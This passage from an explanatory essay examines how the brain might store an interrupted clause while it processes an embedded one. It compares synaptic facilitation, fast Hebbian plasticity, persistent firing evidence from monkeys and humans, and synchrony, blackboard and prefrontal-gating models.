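The equations show how quickly this happens. Suppose speech runs at three words a second, a different set of neurons fires at 20 spikes a second for each word, and U₀ = 0.2, τ_f = 1 s and τ_d = 0.5 s. The table gives the state of each set's synapses at the end of the sentence "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary".

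| Neurons that fired at | Release probability, u | Transmitter left, x | Strength, u × x |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| "John" | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| "disliked" | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| "Mary" | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A general burst of input would reactivate the states at "John" and "disliked" more strongly than the interrupted state at "that". The neurons for "Mary" are briefly short of transmitter, but about a tenth of a second later they too would be reactivated more strongly than those for "that". In a network that reuses its units, some neurons would fire at both "that" and "Mary". These end with a release probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for neurons that fired only at "Mary", so the earlier firing leaves almost no trace.

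### The synaptic theory of working memory

Facilitation works better for the task Mongillo, Omri Barak and Tsodyks considered in 2008, remembering a familiar item for a few seconds. In their theory, earlier learning has already formed strong connections among the neurons that represent the item. Seeing the item makes these neurons fire, which facilitates their synapses, and they can then fall silent. When a weak signal later reaches all the neurons in the area, this group excites itself more than any other group does, so the group fires again and the memory returns. Each reactivation renews the facilitation, so periodic reactivation can maintain the memory.

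Facilitation can also support several memories in neurons that keep firing. Rolls, Dempere-Marco and Deco (2013), in *Holding Multiple Items in Short Term Memory*, simulated a network in which each memory used a tenth of the neurons. The network kept nine memories active at once with facilitation and many fewer without it.

Fiebig and Lansner see the inability to store new associations as a severe shortcoming of all such models. Facilitation can only select among groups of neurons that earlier learning has joined. The state halfway through a sentence about Bill's annoyance is usually new, so no such group exists for it. Reactivating the familiar groups for "Bill" and "annoyed" would bring back the words but not the relation between them.

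### Fast Hebbian change

Long-term potentiation, the best-known Hebbian change, develops too slowly and lasts too long for working memory, but experimenters have found faster forms. Fiebig and Lansner cite work in which one brief burst of several closely spaced stimuli was enough to produce a Hebbian change called short-term potentiation. It faded in two phases, with time constants of about 1.6 and 19 minutes.

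The main doubt about speed is whether the synaptic change takes effect soon enough. According to Fiebig and Lansner, computer models of one early form of potentiation suggest that synaptic strength can change considerably some seconds after the trigger. "John disliked Mary" takes about one second to say, so a change that took several seconds to appear would come too late for the listener. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* explains that its underlying theory of working memory relied on activity instead of synaptic change for a similar reason. The experiments behind that theory presented items in rapid succession, and such brief items seemed unlikely to trigger Hebbian change. Spoken words last longer, so the doubt is less serious for sentences, but it remains.

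The slow decay is also a problem. With a time constant of 1.6 minutes, a saved state keeps 98% of its strength through a two-second clause, but it still has 81% after 20 seconds, when the speaker may have finished several more sentences. To avoid the interference between sentences that McClelland and Kawamoto warned about, a brain would need to erase old states, perhaps by something like the delta rule. Models of plasticity have long included a calcium threshold below which a synapse weakens instead of strengthening, so erasing old states is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens between sentences.

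Short-term potentiation is also unusual in that it fades more with use than with time. In one experiment it lasted six hours when the sending neurons produced few or no spikes. That would suit a memory that isn't used until it is needed. In the recursion problem, though, the same neurons immediately process the inner clause, and their spikes could make the memory fade.

Fiebig and Lansner tested whether a fast Hebbian rule could support working memory in a simulation with realistic spiking neurons. They gave the memory a time constant of five seconds, about a nineteenth as long as that of the faster phase in the experiments. The network had to learn lists of 12 items, presented one every two seconds, and then had 45 seconds to recall them. It recalled items spontaneously, when background noise occasionally set off a burst of about a tenth of a second in which the neurons for one item fired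 together.

The network recalled between five and eight of the 12 items, and did best on those near the beginning and end of the list. People show the same pattern, and Fiebig and Lansner compared the network with 500 people aged 35 to 55 who had learned lists of 12 nouns. Early items did well because they faced less competition, so they could reactivate repeatedly, and each reactivation strengthened them. Items in the middle of the list then had to compete with these stronger ones. The network recalled middle items only 20% to 30% of the time without a cue, but about 80% of the time when it received half of the pattern as a cue.

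In another run, Fiebig and Lansner reduced the background noise by 24% during learning, which largely prevented items from reactivating between presentations. The network later recalled only the last five items without a cue, but a cue could nearly always retrieve the earlier ones. This is close to what an interrupted state requires, since the memory must stay inactive while the network does something else and reactivate when a suitable cue arrives.

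But the 12 items shared no neurons. Each used its own 480, which together made up the whole excitatory population of 5,760. The simulation therefore shows that fast Hebbian change can join neurons into a new group within a second and bring the group back later. It does not show that one set of neurons can hold a pattern for Bill, take on a different pattern for John, and then recover the first, which is where similar states interfere.

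*An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity* (Fiebig, Herman and Lansner, 2020) extended the model to several brain areas. Fast Hebbian change links long-term memories in other areas to a temporary pattern in the prefrontal cortex, which works as an index. Reactivating the index reactivates the memories, and a cue for one item can bring back another through the index. The index resembles a computer's pointer, since the prefrontal cortex would need some units of its own for every saved state but not a complete copy of the state. The other areas would still have to rebuild the state from memories they already store, so a new combination might come back only in pieces.

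### Evidence from people and animals

Most neuroscientists long assumed that working memory depends on steady firing. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex that keep firing after a stimulus disappears. In *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* (2021), Wang describes this activity as an attractor, a pattern that a circuit sustains by exciting itself, and considers it compatible with firing that varies over time.

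Critics attribute much of the apparent steadiness of the firing to averaging. If a neuron fires in short bursts at different moments on different trials, the average over many trials looks smooth. The Picower Institute's *To understand working memory, scientists must resolve this debate* reports that Earl Miller of MIT, one of the leading critics, accepts that spikes help to maintain working memory and disputes only how persistent they are.

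Memories that people set aside and later resume are the most relevant to recursion. In several experiments, participants held more than one item in memory and learned which they would need first. Brain activity that identified the other item fell to baseline, yet they could still recall it. Nathan Rose and colleagues then applied a magnetic pulse to the scalp. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026) reports that activity specific to the unattended item re-emerged and that the pulse also affected memory performance. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Retrieving Short-Term Memories* presented the work as evidence that working memory can hold information in an inactive state.

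The synaptic theory predicts that a general pulse can revive a specific memory. But measurements from outside the skull can miss weak activity, so the item may have remained weakly active. Some researchers also think that people retrieve such items from long-term memory for recent events. The revival fits facilitation and Hebbian change equally well, because one familiar item doesn't require a new binding.

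In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) trained three monkeys to remember a location. A square appeared for 50 milliseconds at one of eight positions, and about a second and a half later the monkey had to look where the square had been. Probes in the prefrontal cortex recorded an average of 329 units (single neurons or small clusters) at once in each of 25 sessions. The team then trained a computer program to infer the location from the firing at each moment of a single trial.

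The program's confidence switched between high "On" states, which lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and low "Off" states, which lasted 146 milliseconds. The remembered location explained 8.2% of the variation in firing rates during On states but only 0.7% during Off states, when the neurons fired no more than they had before the square appeared.

To find out where the information went, Panichello and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within ten milliseconds of the other, as a working connection between them would produce. They found this effect in 1.36% of the roughly 52,000 pairs they checked per session. Which pairs showed it depended on the remembered location, even in the Off states alone. Pairs in which both neurons had responded to a given location at the start showed the effect during the delay 2.5 times as often as chance would predict.

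This is the most direct evidence that the connections hold the memory when the firing does not, but it leaves the main question about fast weights open. Coordinated firing is an indirect measure of synaptic strength, since two neurons can also fire together because a third drives both. The changes may also not have been Hebbian. If neurons that respond to the same location were already connected, facilitation could have made those connections temporarily more effective. The gaps were also short, since "John disliked Mary" lasts about seven times as long as the average Off state, and the monkeys didn't have to use those neurons for another task in the meantime.

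A newer study, *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found less silence in recordings from two monkeys on a similar task with a three-second delay. In one trial, when the monkey was remembering a location that the recorded site favoured, the combined firing of 253 units was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond intervals, although single neurons showed little sign of steady activity. For a location the site did not favour, only one interval passed the same test.

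They also looked for moments when all the neurons with the same preferred location fell silent together. Such moments should produce longer gaps between spikes than mixing spikes from different trials would. The method detected silences of 100 milliseconds in simulated data, but it found no silences in the real data. The neurons seemed instead to fire at different times, so that together they covered the whole delay.

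The information in the firing still fluctuated. During Off states, the neurons' preference for particular locations weakened by 77.6%, and Off states were associated with errors. But when one area was in an Off state, a connected area often was not. Neurons in the parietal cortex lost only 30.3% of their preference during prefrontal Off states. Simultaneous recordings also gave slightly less information than recordings spliced together from different trials, even while the square was on the screen. Some of the fluctuation may therefore be a general feature of cortical activity rather than a sign that the brain has transferred the memory to its synapses.

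According to both studies, individual neurons do not store the memory by firing steadily, and synapses may play a role. The studies differ on whether the memory is ever absent from firing across the whole brain. Panichello and colleagues recorded from one small region at a time, so neurons elsewhere could have kept encoding the location in their firing during the Off states.

Other evidence for storage in synapses is less specific. MIT News reported that simulated networks with short-term synaptic changes matched an animal's recorded activity better than networks that relied on persistent firing alone. *Mapping the Short-Term Plasticity of Working Memory*, from Neuroscience News, describes mice with a mutation in Munc13-1, a protein that helps terminals release transmitter. The mice kept returning to arms of a maze where they had already taken the reward. This evidence is causal, but the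 protein acts in the sending neuron, so the result supports facilitation more than an outer product.

The neuroscientist Eelke Spaak doubts that working memory depends on sustained firing. In Radboud University's *How the brain briefly remembers*, he describes plans to estimate how connections between neurons change as rats and human patients perform memory tasks. His hypothesis is that remembering a six would quickly produce a different pattern of connections from remembering an eight. He says that if such changes occur in working memory, their mechanism is unknown.

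### Synchrony, blackboards and prefrontal gates

A brain might also bind Bill to his annoyance through the timing of neural signals, without fast weights. Von der Malsburg had suggested that neurons for parts of the same object match in the fine timing of their signals, and in 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde developed a version for reasoning. In their scheme, the neurons for Bill would fire in step with those for "the one annoyed", while the neurons for John would fire in step with those for "the one who dislikes" at a different point in a repeating cycle. The timing records the bindings, so no synapse has to change.

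How precisely neurons can keep time limits the number of items. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and each group takes five milliseconds, there is room for five groups. With synchrony, the network does not have to copy Bill's pattern, but it has to keep the pattern firing throughout the inner clause. To represent a sentence that uses one verb twice, such as "Bill disliked that John disliked Mary", the network also needs a second set of role neurons for "disliked". Otherwise Bill and John would both fire in step with the same role neurons, and the things they disliked would both fire in step with another.

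Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps proposed a neural blackboard in 2006. In their model, a word's representation stays in place because its meaning depends on its neurons' long-term connections to the rest of the brain. The blackboard contains spare groups of neurons for nouns, verbs and clauses, and gated circuits that can join any noun group to any verb group as agent or object. In the sentence about Bill, "Bill" and "annoyed" would link to one noun group and one verb group, and "John", "disliked" and "Mary" to others. Sustained activity in the circuits between the groups keeps them linked.

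The blackboard never overwrites Bill's clause, so it has nothing to restore, and it does not copy the activity vector for Bill. But every noun group needs a circuit to every verb group for each role. Ten of each with two roles would require 200 circuits, all of which must be in place before the listener hears the sentence. Much like Hinton's option of separate units for every part, the blackboard duplicates structure instead of activity, although it does not need to duplicate words.

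Randall O'Reilly and colleagues rely on the copying that Hinton hoped to avoid. In their account, small groups of prefrontal neurons hold patterns by continued firing, and the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, operate learned gates that control what each group stores and when. The brain could save Bill's state by copying it into one group before the inner clause and releasing it afterwards. In a 2013 model by Trenton Kriete, O'Reilly and others, one prefrontal group could also store the location of another group instead of its contents, which is almost a pointer in the computer scientist's sense. If the brain works this way, the claim that it does not copy activity vectors is wrong, at least for small ones.

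In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (2014), O'Reilly and colleagues also reject the assumption that thought is fully systematic. They argue that most of the cortex learns responses tied to particular contexts, and that people become partly systematic through the prefrontal system and a great deal of learning. Their account fits Johnson's doubts about language and the uneven performance of trained networks better than a Classical architecture does. Unlike a Classical architecture, it also predicts that people will be better at returning to an outer clause after an embedded one in familiar kinds of sentence, because they have to learn when to open the gates.

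### Testing an embedded clause

No published experiment appears to have tested whether synapses store the outer clause while a person understands an inner one. The monkeys remembered one location, and the people in the magnetic pulse experiments remembered separate items with no structure to resume. The closest evidence from language suggests that the brain uses ongoing activity instead. Matthew Nelson, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported in 2017 that in patients with implanted brain electrodes, activity in language areas rose with each word of an unfinished phrase and dropped when the words could be combined. If the brain stored unfinished material entirely in silent synapses, there would be no obvious reason for activity to build up. But each electrode measured the total activity near it, so the results can't show whether the earlier words remained active.

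A direct test could use sentences such as "The man the boy kissed moved". Researchers would first learn to identify the activity that represents the man and the boy in a listener's brain, then look for the man's representation during "the boy kissed". If they could still find it, possibly in a different area, the brain would be keeping a copy or an active binding. If it disappeared, a general pulse might bring it back, and what came back with it would help to distinguish the mechanisms. Facilitation should revive the man and the boy together, without indicating which one had yet to move. With fast Hebbian storage, a cue from the outer clause should revive the man and his unfinished role, but not the boy. Failing to find the man's representation would be weak evidence by itself, because electrodes sample a small part of the brain and the copy could be somewhere else.
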